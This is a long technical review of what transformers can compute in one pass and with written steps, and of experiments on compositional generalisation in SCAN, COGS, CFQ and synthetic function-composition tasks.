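The output at position i is a weighted average over all pairs of positions j and k, where each pair contributes the coordinate-by-coordinate product of its two values. If i is the question about John, j the entry for John's mother, and k the entry for Helen's profession, the first dot product can match John in i with John in j, and the second can match Helen in j with Helen in k. One layer can then do both hops. A text of n tokens has n³ triples, but each triple's score is a sum of terms that involve only two positions each, so the calculation reduces to matrix multiplication. In principle, this takes about n^2.37 steps, compared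 with n² for ordinary attention.

The experiments tested one-layer models on four tasks, with inputs of at most 64 tokens. In the composition task, the model received a list of 25 to 30 numbers defining a function f and had to decide whether f(f(0)) = 0. Only Strassen attention and an older method that also scores triples reached high accuracy on all four tasks, and Strassen attention trained faster.

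These results don't test the theorems very directly. The ordinary layer in the composition task had one head with 16 coordinates. At 16 bits per number, it can pass on 272 bits, and a list of 30 entries takes only about 147. The inequality of Peng and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out success at this size, and the ordinary layer's weaker results may have come from training. Kozachinskiy and colleagues didn't train a model with two ordinary layers, which is the obvious alternative to a new kind of attention.

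### Layers as shallow circuits

To study models with many layers, theorists compare a single pass with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each perform a simple operation such as AND. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) recommends circuits over the older classification of grammars because a transformer, like a circuit, computes in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

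A circuit of fixed depth can compute the weighted averages in an attention layer, so a fixed stack of layers is a circuit that gets wider but not deeper as the text grows. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), what such a stack can compute depends on whether the precision of its numbers grows with the text. With growing precision, it can count and belongs to a class called TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with fixed precision it belongs to a weaker class, AC⁰.

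The table follows the account of these classes by He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Can do | Can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR, NOT, with any number of inputs | Fixed | Add two long numbers | Tell whether the number of 1s is odd |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority | Fixed | Count, multiply, divide, sort | Track shuffles of five objects (if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ) |
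| NC¹ | AND, OR, NOT, with two inputs | Grows as log n | Track shuffles of five objects | |

In the task He and colleagues use, each of n instructions rearranges five cups in a row, and the goal is to name the final order. The instructions are drawn from the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. If they instead turned a dial with 60 positions, only the total number of turns would matter, so a circuit could add them all up at once. Shuffles are hard because doing shuffle A before shuffle B generally gives a different result from doing B before A, so a total isn't enough to find the final order.

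Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs saves time, because it turns 128 shuffles into 64, then 32, and leaves one after seven rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, and a fixed stack has a fixed number of layers. Nobody has found a method of fixed depth, and finding one would prove that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. Most theorists think the classes are different. Assuming a slightly stronger form of this conjecture, He and colleagues prove that a fixed stack can do no better than guess on long random lists, so it would be right about once in 60 times. A fixed stack whose numbers have fixed precision must fail on some long lists, and the proof needs no conjecture.

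They also trained small transformers to give the running result at every position without writing out intermediate steps. Models with 2, 4 and 8 layers tracked about 8, 30 and 110 shuffles correctly. That is much more than one shuffle per layer, and the count grew roughly with the square of the number of layers, though three models are limited evidence for that trend.

The same experiments also suggest that a theorem doesn't explain every failure. He and colleagues used a different set of 60 operations for which a circuit of fixed depth does exist. Without written steps, their trained models were still right only a quarter of the time on lists of 128. Suitable weights exist in principle for a large enough model, but training didn't find them.

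### How many layers does a chain of hops need?

The result on shuffles rests on a conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that doesn't. Their task is a chain of L lookups, and the text presents the lists in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them. A model whose heads can attend only to earlier positions fails with L layers if

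Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. With L + 1 layers, a small model can do it. So in the worst case a language model needs an extra layer for each extra hop.

A transformer that can attend in both directions needs only about log L layers, because it can join hops in pairs, then join the pairs, as with the shuffles. A language model can't do this when the list for the second hop comes before the list for the first, because what it computes at the earlier list can't depend on the later one.

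Memory imposes other limits. Peng and colleagues point out that a computer can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers using very little working memory, by recomputing the vectors of earlier layers as needed. Such a transformer therefore cannot solve problems that need more memory than that on long inputs. If standard conjectures hold, these problems include deciding whether a series of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. *Let Me Think!* (2025) makes a similar argument about deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

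Peng and colleagues' result can't explain why models multiplied long numbers badly in Dziri and colleagues' *Faith and Fate*, although Peng's group thinks it goes a long way towards explaining the failures reported there. Evaluating an arbitrary arithmetic circuit is a hard problem of the kind Peng's group describes, but multiplying two whole numbers is an easy special case in TC⁰. The multiplication failures need another explanation, such as what the models had learned.

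### Why written steps add power

If the model writes "Helen" before it answers, the question about John's mother becomes two one-hop questions. The next pass starts from a position that holds Helen's name, so a head there can search for her profession. Writing the intermediate result gives the model a query that depends on an earlier lookup, which the single layer lacked.

A model that writes T tokens runs its layers T times in sequence, so the depth of the equivalent circuit grows with the length of its answer. Chen and colleagues show that a single layer can follow a chain of L lookups if it writes L steps. They also cite earlier proofs that a transformer of fixed depth can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm if it writes enough steps.

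Writing a few steps doesn't help much in theory. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that if the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model stays in TC⁰. With so few steps, a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel and keep the chain in which every token is what the model would have written. Two symbols and ten steps, for example, give only 1,024 chains. In a related result, Peng and colleagues prove that one layer needs a number of steps that grows at least as √(n/(Hdp)) to apply a function repeatedly when n is large.

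The tokens also have to carry information. He and colleagues prove that replacing the written steps with filler, or with any text that doesn't depend on them, lowers accuracy to what a shallow circuit can reach. Extra tokens with fixed content make the computation wider but not deeper. A fixed number of latent steps has the same limit. So does a looped transformer, which sends its state through the same layers several times, unless the number of loops grows with the input.

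Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on the depth of one pass for Google's Gemma 3 models. They count the longest sequence of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, between one token and the next. For the model with 1 billion parameters the sequence is at most 4,490 operations long, and for the one with 27 billion it is at most 11,662. Length of text hardly matters, as it accounts for only 120 of the 4,490. Any computation that needs a longer sequence has to pass through written tokens. (These operations are tiny, and a single hop may take a great many of them.)

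### Can attention compose exactly?

All these limits concern depth. Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, argues that softmax attention has a problem with composition at any depth. Let w₁w₂ be the sequence w₁ followed by w₂, and let D be the model's output for a sequence. Strict composition requires

D(w₁w₂) = D(w₁) ⊕ D(w₂)

where ⊕ joins two outputs end to end. The task also has equivalences, and sequences that mean the same must produce the same output. In one of Sargsyan's tasks, the symbols a and b stand for the two ways of going round a doughnut, and the model has to draw the loop that a sequence describes. The sequences ab and ba count as equivalent because one loop can slide into the other.

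Sargsyan proves that no model with a softmax attention layer over the whole input can meet both requirements, whatever its weights. The proof compares any w₁ followed by ab with the same w₁ followed by ba. Together, the two requirements imply that the outputs are equal. But softmax gives every position positive attention weight, so the vectors in the w₁ part depend on which tokens follow and in what order. The output for w₁ therefore changes, a contradiction.

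Different tokens don't always produce a different output. If a model's value matrices contain only zeros, nothing passes between positions, whatever the attention weights are. And a model that drew the same motionless loop for every sequence would meet both requirements. So the theorem can't be true for every setting of the weights. Sargsyan also proves a more general version, which drops the equivalences and covers "generic" weights, meaning all but exceptional settings. That version is safer to rely on.

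Sargsyan instead proposes drawing each symbol's loop with a separate small network and then joining the loops. This design doesn't pass the same test, because drawing a's loop and then b's traces a different curve from drawing them in the other order. The theorem about the design requires only that one curve can be deformed into the other. For the doughnut, the version in the experiments counts the a's and b's and always draws the a's first, so it respects the equivalence but isn't strictly compositional.

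In another experiment, the shape was a pair of circles touching at one point, and the models trained on only six sequences of one or two symbols. On sequences of ten symbols, the transformer's error was ten times that of the alternative. But the transformer had barely learned the task, since it put only 33% of segments on the correct circle even for sequences of two symbols, a length it had trained on. The alternative got 100% because its design guarantees it. The experiment is good evidence for building in a known rule, but much weaker evidence about what attention can learn from plentiful data.

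Attention over a whole sequence doesn't normally keep its segments perfectly independent, but that is far from showing that it composes badly. A head can give an irrelevant position a weight of 0.0003 or far less, and a mask that stops it from attending across segments removes the influence entirely. Sargsyan grants that a transformer can learn to approximate compositional behaviour, but rightly warns that nothing in the architecture guarantees that the approximation will hold for sequences longer than those in training.

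Perfect independence would also be a poor design for language, where the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "bank" depends on its neighbours. The principle of compositionality doesn't require independence either, because it allows any function to combine the meanings of the parts. Sargsyan's equation allows only joining them end to end, so a system can violate the equation and still satisfy the principle.

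### From long inputs to real models

Most theorems about depth describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't rule out computing any function on inputs of a fixed length, because a large enough circuit could store the answer to every such input in a table.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long a prompt would have to be before Chen and colleagues' inequality applied to real models. For a 28-layer version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. The inequality is very loose, so the model can't necessarily chain that many lookups. For one layer of the same model, the inequality gives about 10⁷⁶ tokens, while Peng and colleagues' bit count already rules out perfect answers for a list of about 4,700 entries. Finding a given model's actual limit requires experiments. The two-layer transformers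 that He and colleagues trained, for example, lost track after about eight shuffles.

When a model writes out intermediate steps, the limits proved for a single pass apply to the computation between one token and the next, not to the answer as a whole. Any step the model skips must fit within one pass, and so must the final move from the last written step to the answer.

The proofs that written steps are enough assume the weights carry out each step correctly, but don't show that training finds such weights. A model that got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected a mistake would complete a 100-step chain without error 37% of the time.

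## Do transformers generalise to combinations they were not trained on?

Theorems about depth describe what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights. To find out what transformers learn in training, researchers train a model on some combinations of familiar parts and test it on others. Small transformers did so badly on the first of these tests that many researchers blamed the architecture. Later experiments suggest that the training data explains more of the failure, and show that some apparent successes are misleading.

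### Three early tests

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of commands in simplified English that a model has to translate into actions. For example, "look opposite left twice" becomes turn left, turn left, look, turn left, turn left, look. In one version, the word "jump" appears in training only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appear in commands of every kind. The model then has to translate commands such as "jump opposite right".

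In COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, a model must translate each sentence into a logical formula. The formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" labels word 1 as a hedgehog and word 4 as a cake (counting from zero), and describes an eating event in which the hedgehog eats and the cake is eaten. Some test items put a known word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", which requires Hadley's strong systematicity. Other items put a known structure in a new place. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, but the test includes "The pizza in the oven burned."

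Keysers and colleagues released CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) in the same year. A model has to turn a question into a query for Freebase, a database of facts. They split the questions so that the training and test sets used the same elements about equally often but combined them differently. In a simplified example, the training set might contain "Who directed this film?" and "Did this woman produce that film?", and the test set might contain "Who produced this film?" The more the combinations differed between the two sets, the less accurate the models were.

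*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) repeated the COGS test with new subjects such as "the pizza in the oven", and a small transformer got 0% right, although transformers often score close to 100% on COGS's new uses of single words. On SCAN, accuracy was between 0 and 3% when the training data had few verbs or structures of the relevant kind. *-CFQ* (2020) extended CFQ to test the effect of more data. Extra training examples kept helping, but new combinations remained difficult at every size.

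### Why the gap shrank

Part of the failure came from how the tests were designed. COGS numbers nouns by their position in the sentence, and in training no noun with a low number had a phrase like "in the oven" attached to it. Wu and colleagues (2023) weakened this pattern by adding filler words such as "um" and by moving objects to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was sold." Accuracy on subjects with attached phrases, which did not appear in training, rose from 0% to 20.5%.

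"Jump" is one of only four verbs in SCAN that behave alike, which gives a model little reason to treat verbs as a class. Patel and colleagues (2022) added more verbs, and transformers then came close to a perfect score on "jump". Csordás and colleagues (2021) improved transformers' results on tests of this kind with simple adjustments, including changes to the architecture. Later work has borrowed one of their settings, which encodes the distance between two tokens instead of each token's place in the text.

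Jabbar and colleagues found in 2025 that large pretrained models have no trouble with the new subjects in COGS. But ordinary text contains many sentences like "The man in the hat smiled", so the combination isn't new to these models. When a large model's training text is secret, researchers can't be sure that the combinations in any test are new to it.

*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues compared how well pretrained models of different sizes handled new combinations. After further training on the task, larger models did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. When the researchers instead put examples in the prompt, larger models did better, but smaller models with the further training still beat them.

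Sun and colleagues (2023) found that different tests of compositional generalisation rank the same models in different orders, so at least some of the tests must also be measuring something else.

### Variety of the right kind

Moisio and colleagues think that COGS's structures were hard for transformers because the training data contained so few kinds of structure. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase: a name, a simple noun ("a cat"), and a noun with a prepositional phrase ("a cat on a mat"). They call the number of ways of building a type of phrase its type diversity. They rebuilt the COGS training set, adding one kind of variety at a time, and tested each version on sentences whose subjects contained prepositional phrases, which never happened in training. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it, and each accuracy is an average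 over 12 training runs.

| Added to the training data | Accuracy on the new subjects |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects only | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

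The extra tenses added the wrong kind of variety, since they don't change noun phrases, and the small gain from them was well within the variation between runs. Adding data without adding variety didn't help either. The "Nothing" row includes 60% more sentences than the original set, made by swapping words, and without them the score was 2.1%.

The additions probably help a model learn that noun phrases are interchangeable. If "a dog eating a bone" and "a cat that walked" both appear as subjects and as objects, then whatever can be an object can probably be a subject. But interpolation could also explain the result, because the additions give the model more sentences that resemble the test sentences. The experiment shows what the data must contain, but not whether the model then applies a rule.

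In a more controlled experiment, Moisio and colleagues made 120 versions of SCAN of about equal size and trained 14 small transformers on each. They held back the word "jump", the structure "opposite", and one way of ordering three clauses, apart from a minimal example of each. They then varied how many invented items of each type the training data contained. For example, they invented the structure "avaa", where "walk avaa left" means turn left, walk, turn left, turn left. Accuracy on a held-back item was about 0 to 3% when the training data had little variety of that type, and rose to between 60 and 90% when it had enough. The results were much the same for the word and the two structures, which counts against the earlier view that structures are inherently harder for transformers.

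More variety can lower accuracy when the amount of training data is fixed. With 90 extra verbs in training, adding 90 extra structures reduced accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, presumably because each item then had fewer examples. More natural language was also harder. On SLOG, a successor to COGS that concentrates on structures, added variety and a simpler formula notation raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%, and accuracy on relative clauses in subjects only from 0% to 1.8%.

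In these results, accuracy rose when the training data became more varied, even though the added variety made the training combinations differ more from those in the test, which by CFQ's measure should make the test harder. That measure increases both when the test moves away from the training data and when the training data spread out around the test, but only the first makes the task harder.

### Connected combinations

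*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) uses more abstract tasks. Each task adds together a few modules, which are matrices of weights, to form a small neural network, and a model has to reproduce that network's output for any input. Choosing three modules out of 16 gives 560 combinations, and larger task families have far more combinations than a model could see in training.

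Most of the experiments used plain feed-forward networks without attention. As the task families and the networks grew, the networks did better on combinations left out of training, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. When each task combined three of 16 modules, large enough networks explained between 95% and 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. This held whether the task was specified by a code, by an instruction in words or only by examples. Transformers needed less data, which suggests that the architecture affects how efficiently a model learns to combine modules but isn't the only source of the ability.

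Scaling led to generalisation only when the training combinations were connected, meaning that no group of modules appeared only with its own members. For example, suppose that each item has a hidden value a if it comes first and b if it comes second, and that the answer is the sum of the two. Training includes every pairing of items 1 and 2, and every pairing of items 3 and 4. Adding 10 to the a-values of items 3 and 4 and subtracting 10 from their b-values leaves every training answer unchanged, but lowers the answer for item 1 followed by item 3 by 10. The training data fit both sets of values, so no learner could work out the right answer from them. One training example that pairs item 1 with item 3 would remove the ambiguity.

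Redhardt and colleagues prove that the same kind of ambiguity affects their tasks, and their networks failed when the combinations were disconnected. Accuracy fell noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common. They also prove that a network can represent the general solution with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but this doesn't guarantee that training finds that solution.

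In the networks that generalised, a linear probe could identify from the internal activations which modules made up a new task, even when the task description had scrambled that information. In the networks that failed, the information was often missing from the deeper layers, even when the input had listed the modules explicitly. These results are evidence about the networks' representations as well as their behaviour, but they don't prove that a network uses the information a probe can decode.

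Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations in training. They found that in vision models, too, more diverse data improved generalisation, but more data alone did not.

### Which unseen cases can a pattern matcher reach?

Critics often call transformers pattern matchers without defining the term. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of *The Coverage Principle*, defines it in a way that predicts which new cases a pattern matcher can handle.

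In their simplest task, the input is three tokens. One function combines the first two into a hidden result, and another combines that result with the third token. Both functions are random tables, so there is no arithmetic or grammar to exploit. A learner can still reason by substitution:

1. Training shows that a, b, g gives t and that c, d, g also gives t. So "a, b" and "c, d" behave alike in the one context they share.
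2. Training also shows that a, b, h gives u.
3. Swapping "c, d" for "a, b" predicts that c, d, h gives u as well, though that input never appeared.

Chang and colleagues count an input as covered by training if a chain of such swaps leads from a training example to that input. This is stricter than requiring each part to appear somewhere in training. They define pattern matching as whatever a learner can do within this coverage.

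An eight-layer model was trained on a task with 50 tokens and tested on inputs that combined familiar table entries in new ways. With 5,000 training examples, every such input had at least one shared context to support swapping one part for another, but in practice one was not enough. A model trained on 10,000 examples learned the well-supported cases much sooner than the poorly supported ones. On inputs that needed a table entry missing from training, its accuracy stayed at chance however long it trained, as any learner's would, because the entries are random. At around 20,000 training examples, of about 61,000 possible, accuracy on the new combinations jumped to nearly 100%.

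The amount of data needed grew roughly as the number of tokens to the power 2.26, while the number of possible inputs grows as the cube of the number of tokens. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplies the possible inputs by 8 but the necessary examples by about 4.8. The models do generalise, but they need a lot of data to do so. The rate of growth was the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

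Substitution fails when one token affects the answer in two ways. Suppose an order's size sets its discount rate, and the discount then applies to that size. Two orders with the same rate are not interchangeable, because their sizes still affect the answer. On a task with this structure, the model failed to generalise fully even when trained on 50,000 of the 61,000 possible examples. Extremely long training eventually brought it to 96% accuracy, but it still represented the hidden result differently for each value of the token that mattered twice, which is nearly the opposite of a reusable part by the standards of the 1988 debate.

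Chang and colleagues don't claim that models can only match patterns. Real tasks have regularities that random tables lack. For example, 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3, and the same operation may apply at several steps. A learner that exploits these regularities can generalise beyond what its training data covers.

### A new sequence is not always a new function

A test of new combinations can also be easier than it looks. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with three layers and six heads, to apply a sequence of functions to strings of letters. Each prompt named the functions and gave the string. Direct models learned to give only the final result, while step-by-step models also wrote out each intermediate result.

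One set of six functions does simple things to text:

- Shift replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet.
- Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order.
- Filter keeps only the vowels.
- Mode returns the most frequent letter.
- Concatenate joins two strings.
- Union lists the different letters of two strings in order of appearance.

The six functions can come in 720 orders. Many of these compute the same thing for some or all strings, which Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. Here are two orders of three functions, applied to two words:

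| Order | "banana" | "pepper" |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, then mode, then sort | aaa, a, a | ee, e, e |
| Mode, then sort, then filter | a, a, a | p, p, nothing |

When the most frequent letter is a vowel, as in "banana", both orders return it. A model trained on the first order and tested on the second could therefore answer correctly for such strings by computing the function it had already learned, and it would appear to have generalised to a new sequence of steps.

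To see how much this matters, the researchers ran all the sequences on 1,000 strings and grouped those whose outputs matched. They then made one split in which no group appeared in both training and test, and another in which every test sequence shared a group with a training sequence. The table gives the accuracy of direct models under different standards for what counts as a match.

| Share of strings on which outputs must match | No test sequence has a relative in training | Every test sequence has one |
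|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The top row uses the strictest split, which puts sequences on the same side even if they rarely agree. Direct models almost never got a new function right on this split. The bottom row treats sequences as unrelated unless they agree on at least 95% of strings, so near-duplicates end up on both sides. Defining novelty this way gives a score of 84% on combinations that only seem entirely new.

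In the other set of six functions, each function replaces every letter with another according to a random table, so different sequences practically never compute the same thing. Direct models trained on 24 of the 30 possible two-step sequences scored 0% on the other six. Those trained on 576 of the 720 six-step sequences also scored 0% on the rest. The models had learned the task, since they handled new strings well for the sequences they had trained on. Adding a function that does nothing made the scores nearly perfect. A model that has learned "A, do nothing, B" can use the same function for "do nothing, A, B".

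The direct models probably failed on two-step sequences because they had too little evidence for gradient descent to learn from, though an ideal reasoner would have had enough. Suppose that function 1 turns a into q and function 2 turns c into q. Training then shows that "function 1 on a" and "function 2 on c" lead to the same letter whichever third function follows. If training also shows function 2 on c followed by function 6, the answer is the same for function 1 on a followed by function 6. But with six functions, at most three others could reveal each match, and the models of Chang and colleagues were slow to learn from so few.

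### What this means for reading a benchmark

Pruthi and colleagues propose that a test combination should count as new only if it computes something that no training combination computes. A random split of the SCAN commands can easily break this rule, because it may put one command in training and another with the same translation in the test. For example, "walk and run" and "run after walk" have the same translation, as do "look twice" and "look and look".

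The tests with held-back parts don't have this weakness. No long command in training produces a jump, so no training command has the same translation as "jump opposite right". Likewise, no COGS training sentence has a formula in which "in the oven" is attached to the subject. So equivalence doesn't explain the gains that Moisio's group got from type diversity.

Anyone with the training data can test whether a transformer generalises to new combinations by running the training and test combinations on the same inputs and comparing the results. Nobody outside the company that trained a large pretrained model can do this fully, so a high score on "unseen" combinations is weak evidence that the model composes. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because the training data may lack information that any learner would need, as happens when the training combinations are disconnected.

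Pruthi and colleagues tested whether equivalence matters in a larger model, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B. The model had to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that each have several solutions, which do the same job with different code. The researchers picked nine problems with six solutions each, then gave the model extra training on four of the six solutions for none, five or all nine of the problems. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when the training included other solutions to the same problem, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing function names with random strings made no difference, so the model wasn't just memorising names.

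The Llama 3 experiment supports the small experiments but is less conclusive, as the researchers acknowledge. Real programs differ in length, structure and the libraries they use, and the model improved on a few problems even though its training included no related ones. Llama 3 is also far weaker than current models, so the experiment can't show how they would do.

To use equivalences, a model has to recognise that an unfamiliar sequence belongs to a familiar group. In the experiment with the do-nothing function, the model could do this only after training on four or five of a group's seven members. A model with this skill alone could still answer only questions whose functions it had already learned as a whole.

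### Position and written steps

Step-by-step models did far better than direct models. They were nearly perfect on new sequences of the length they had trained on, even with the random tables where direct models scored 0%. Each step applies one function to a string already written out, and the models saw every function many times in training. Chang and colleagues also found a benefit from writing out intermediate results. For three functions in a row, it reduced the exponent at which the necessary data grew from 2.58 to 1.76. Models with written steps still had trouble when one token mattered twice.

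Step-by-step models were also sensitive to where each function had appeared in training. Pruthi and colleagues started with every function equally likely at every position, then skewed the odds in opposite directions for training and test. At the strongest setting, half the functions at each position were favoured by 220 to 1 in training, and the other half were favoured by the same odds in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the skew increased, for both direct and step-by-step models. Marcus's networks, which were never trained on a 1 in the last place, are the extreme case of this skew.

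A stronger tilt also cut the number of different training sequences from 360 to 50, which could have explained the fall. So the researchers trained other models on equally few sequences without any tilt. Position accounted for nearly all of the fall with the random tables, while both position and the smaller number of sequences contributed with the text functions.

Step-by-step models can also reach a correct answer through incorrect steps. With the text functions, they often gave the correct final string after an incorrect intermediate one, presumably because several routes led to the same result. With the random tables, which have no such alternative routes, the steps were correct as often as the answers.

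### Earlier successes reconsidered

In the widely cited *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to apply five functions in a row to a string of six symbols. Each of the five steps had four functions of its own, plus the option of doing nothing, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Models that wrote out the result of each step generalised to nearly all the combinations after training on about 100 of them. Models that gave only the final result failed to generalise even after training on 2,000.

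The step-by-step result holds under the stricter standard. Each position has its own random tables, so the 3,125 combinations are different functions, and 100 training combinations can account for at most 100 of them. In another version, all five positions share the same four functions, so some combinations are equivalent. It doesn't matter which positions do nothing, only the sequence of the other functions, which leaves 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different functions. That is still far more than the models trained on.

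The same group also tested models on functions that could move out of their usual positions, which raised the number of combinations to about 4 million. Models generalised to only some of these, even when training included examples of such moves. As in the later experiments, models needed some examples of combination, and those that had practised each function only on its own didn't learn to combine them at all.

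Ramesh and colleagues reported that the accuracy of direct models was low but not zero. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the nonzero accuracy to scores that included training combinations and to the do-nothing function. Giving credit for each correct symbol probably contributed too, because guessing among ten symbols is right one time in ten.

One success of the direct models is harder to explain away. In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues paired each of 25 functions that replace symbols with each of 25 that rearrange them. A direct model trained on 250 of the 625 pairs could handle the rest. The pairs are all different functions, though two of them may give the same output on some strings, for instance when their rearrangements differ only in swapping places that hold the same symbol. That happens too rarely to explain success on all 625.

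The conclusion that direct models can't compute new functions is therefore too strong. The exception probably arises because replacing symbols and rearranging them don't interfere with each other. Replacing changes what a symbol is and rearranging changes where it goes, so a network can do them in either order, or in different layers, and get the same result. With two replacements in a row, the network has to finish the first before it can look up the second. If the functions can come in any order, it needs a copy of each one in both early and late layers. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer per function could generalise in this way without writing out intermediate results, but their trained models, with 12 layers for five functions, did not learn to do so.

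## Can training on many small languages make a transformer systematic?

The models that failed on new sequences of functions had trained on one fixed set of functions, so their weights could store what each sequence does. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) prevents this by changing the meanings of the words throughout training. A model then does well only if it learns to work out an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Lake and Baroni call the method meta-learning for compositionality because the model practises learning.

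Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small languages generated by a program. Each language has four words that name colours and three function words that repeat or rearrange colours. The words are nonsense, such as "dax" and "wif", and their meanings change from one language to the next. For each language, the transformer receives 14 study examples, which pair strings of words with rows of coloured circles, and a query to translate. Lake and Baroni freeze the weights after training, so the model's only information about a new language comes from the examples in its input.

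### One language, worked through

These are seven of the 14 study examples from one version of the test language.

| Words | Circles |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |

"Gazzer" appears only on its own, so the query "gazzer wif" asks for a combination that none of the examples shows.

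1. The first four examples give the colours, so "gazzer" is green.
2. "Dax wif" and another example, "blicket wif", show that "wif" repeats the colour before it three times.
3. The answer is green green green.

The query "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif" uses all three function words, "zup", "kiki" and "wif". "Zup" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps the outputs before and after it. Other examples show that "kiki" applies last. So "gazzer zup fep" gives green red green, and "dax wif" gives three yellows. "Kiki" then swaps them to give yellow yellow yellow green red green, which has six circles, while no study example has more than four.

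### People and models on the same test

Lake and Baroni gave this test to 25 people recruited online, who learned the language in stages and could still see the examples while they answered ten new queries. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Their errors followed patterns. In about a quarter of the errors, people translated each word into a single circle, as if "wif" were a colour too. In 23% of the errors involving "kiki", they kept the order of the words when they should have swapped it.

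The best of ten training runs produced a transformer whose most probable answer was right for every query. The ten runs averaged 92.9%. The same kind of transformer, trained in the usual way on the 14 examples alone, scored 0% in all ten runs.

When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers from the best model's probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the figure for people. It also made the same kinds of error as people, but in different proportions. 56% of its errors turned each word into one circle, and 14% of its errors involving "kiki" kept the word order.

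The model resembles people because Lake and Baroni trained it to make similar errors. For one training query in five, they replaced the correct answer with a heuristic one, either a word-by-word translation or the result of applying a rule with its arguments possibly swapped. They chose that share to match people's accuracy. A symbolic program given the correct grammar and the same kinds of error predicted people's answers about as well as the transformer did. The result shows that a transformer can learn both the rules and the errors, but it doesn't explain why people make those errors.

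A further experiment with 22 people went beyond the trained patterns. People tend to assume that a new word has a new meaning, but they relax this assumption when the examples contradict it. The participants followed it in 68% of their answers, while a model trained on the test and on people's free guesses followed it 98% of the time, whatever the examples showed. Lake and Baroni concluded that the model has to train on the kinds of generalisation it will later need.

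They also applied the method to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words between training episodes. On SCAN's "jump" test the error rate fell from 99% to 0.2%, and on COGS's tests of single words in new uses it fell from 6% to 0.9%. On SCAN's tests of longer commands and COGS's tests of new sentence structures, the model got everything wrong.

Lake and Baroni say that they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge", but they also state a limit. Their method lets a standard network handle queries unlike the study examples only if the new language as a whole resembles the training languages.

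### New queries in the test language

Ten queries are a small sample of what one can say in even a tiny language. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, kept the test language and its study examples and generated 100 new queries. They used the version of the model trained only on correct answers, so any mistakes would not be imitations of people's. They ran each query under every possible pairing of words with colours. The model solved 51 queries under every pairing, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

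Goodale and Mascarenhas looked more closely at a small variation on one of the original queries. The model had solved "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which uses the held-out word "gazzer" three times, though the examples show it only on its own. They replaced the first word with a familiar one, as in "fep zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". The answer should be green green green red green red. Over 4,320 runs with the study examples in a fixed order, the model was right 46% of the time. Another 24% of its answers fit a different grouping of the words, which the examples don't suggest but a generous marker might accept. The remaining 30% fit no grouping at all.

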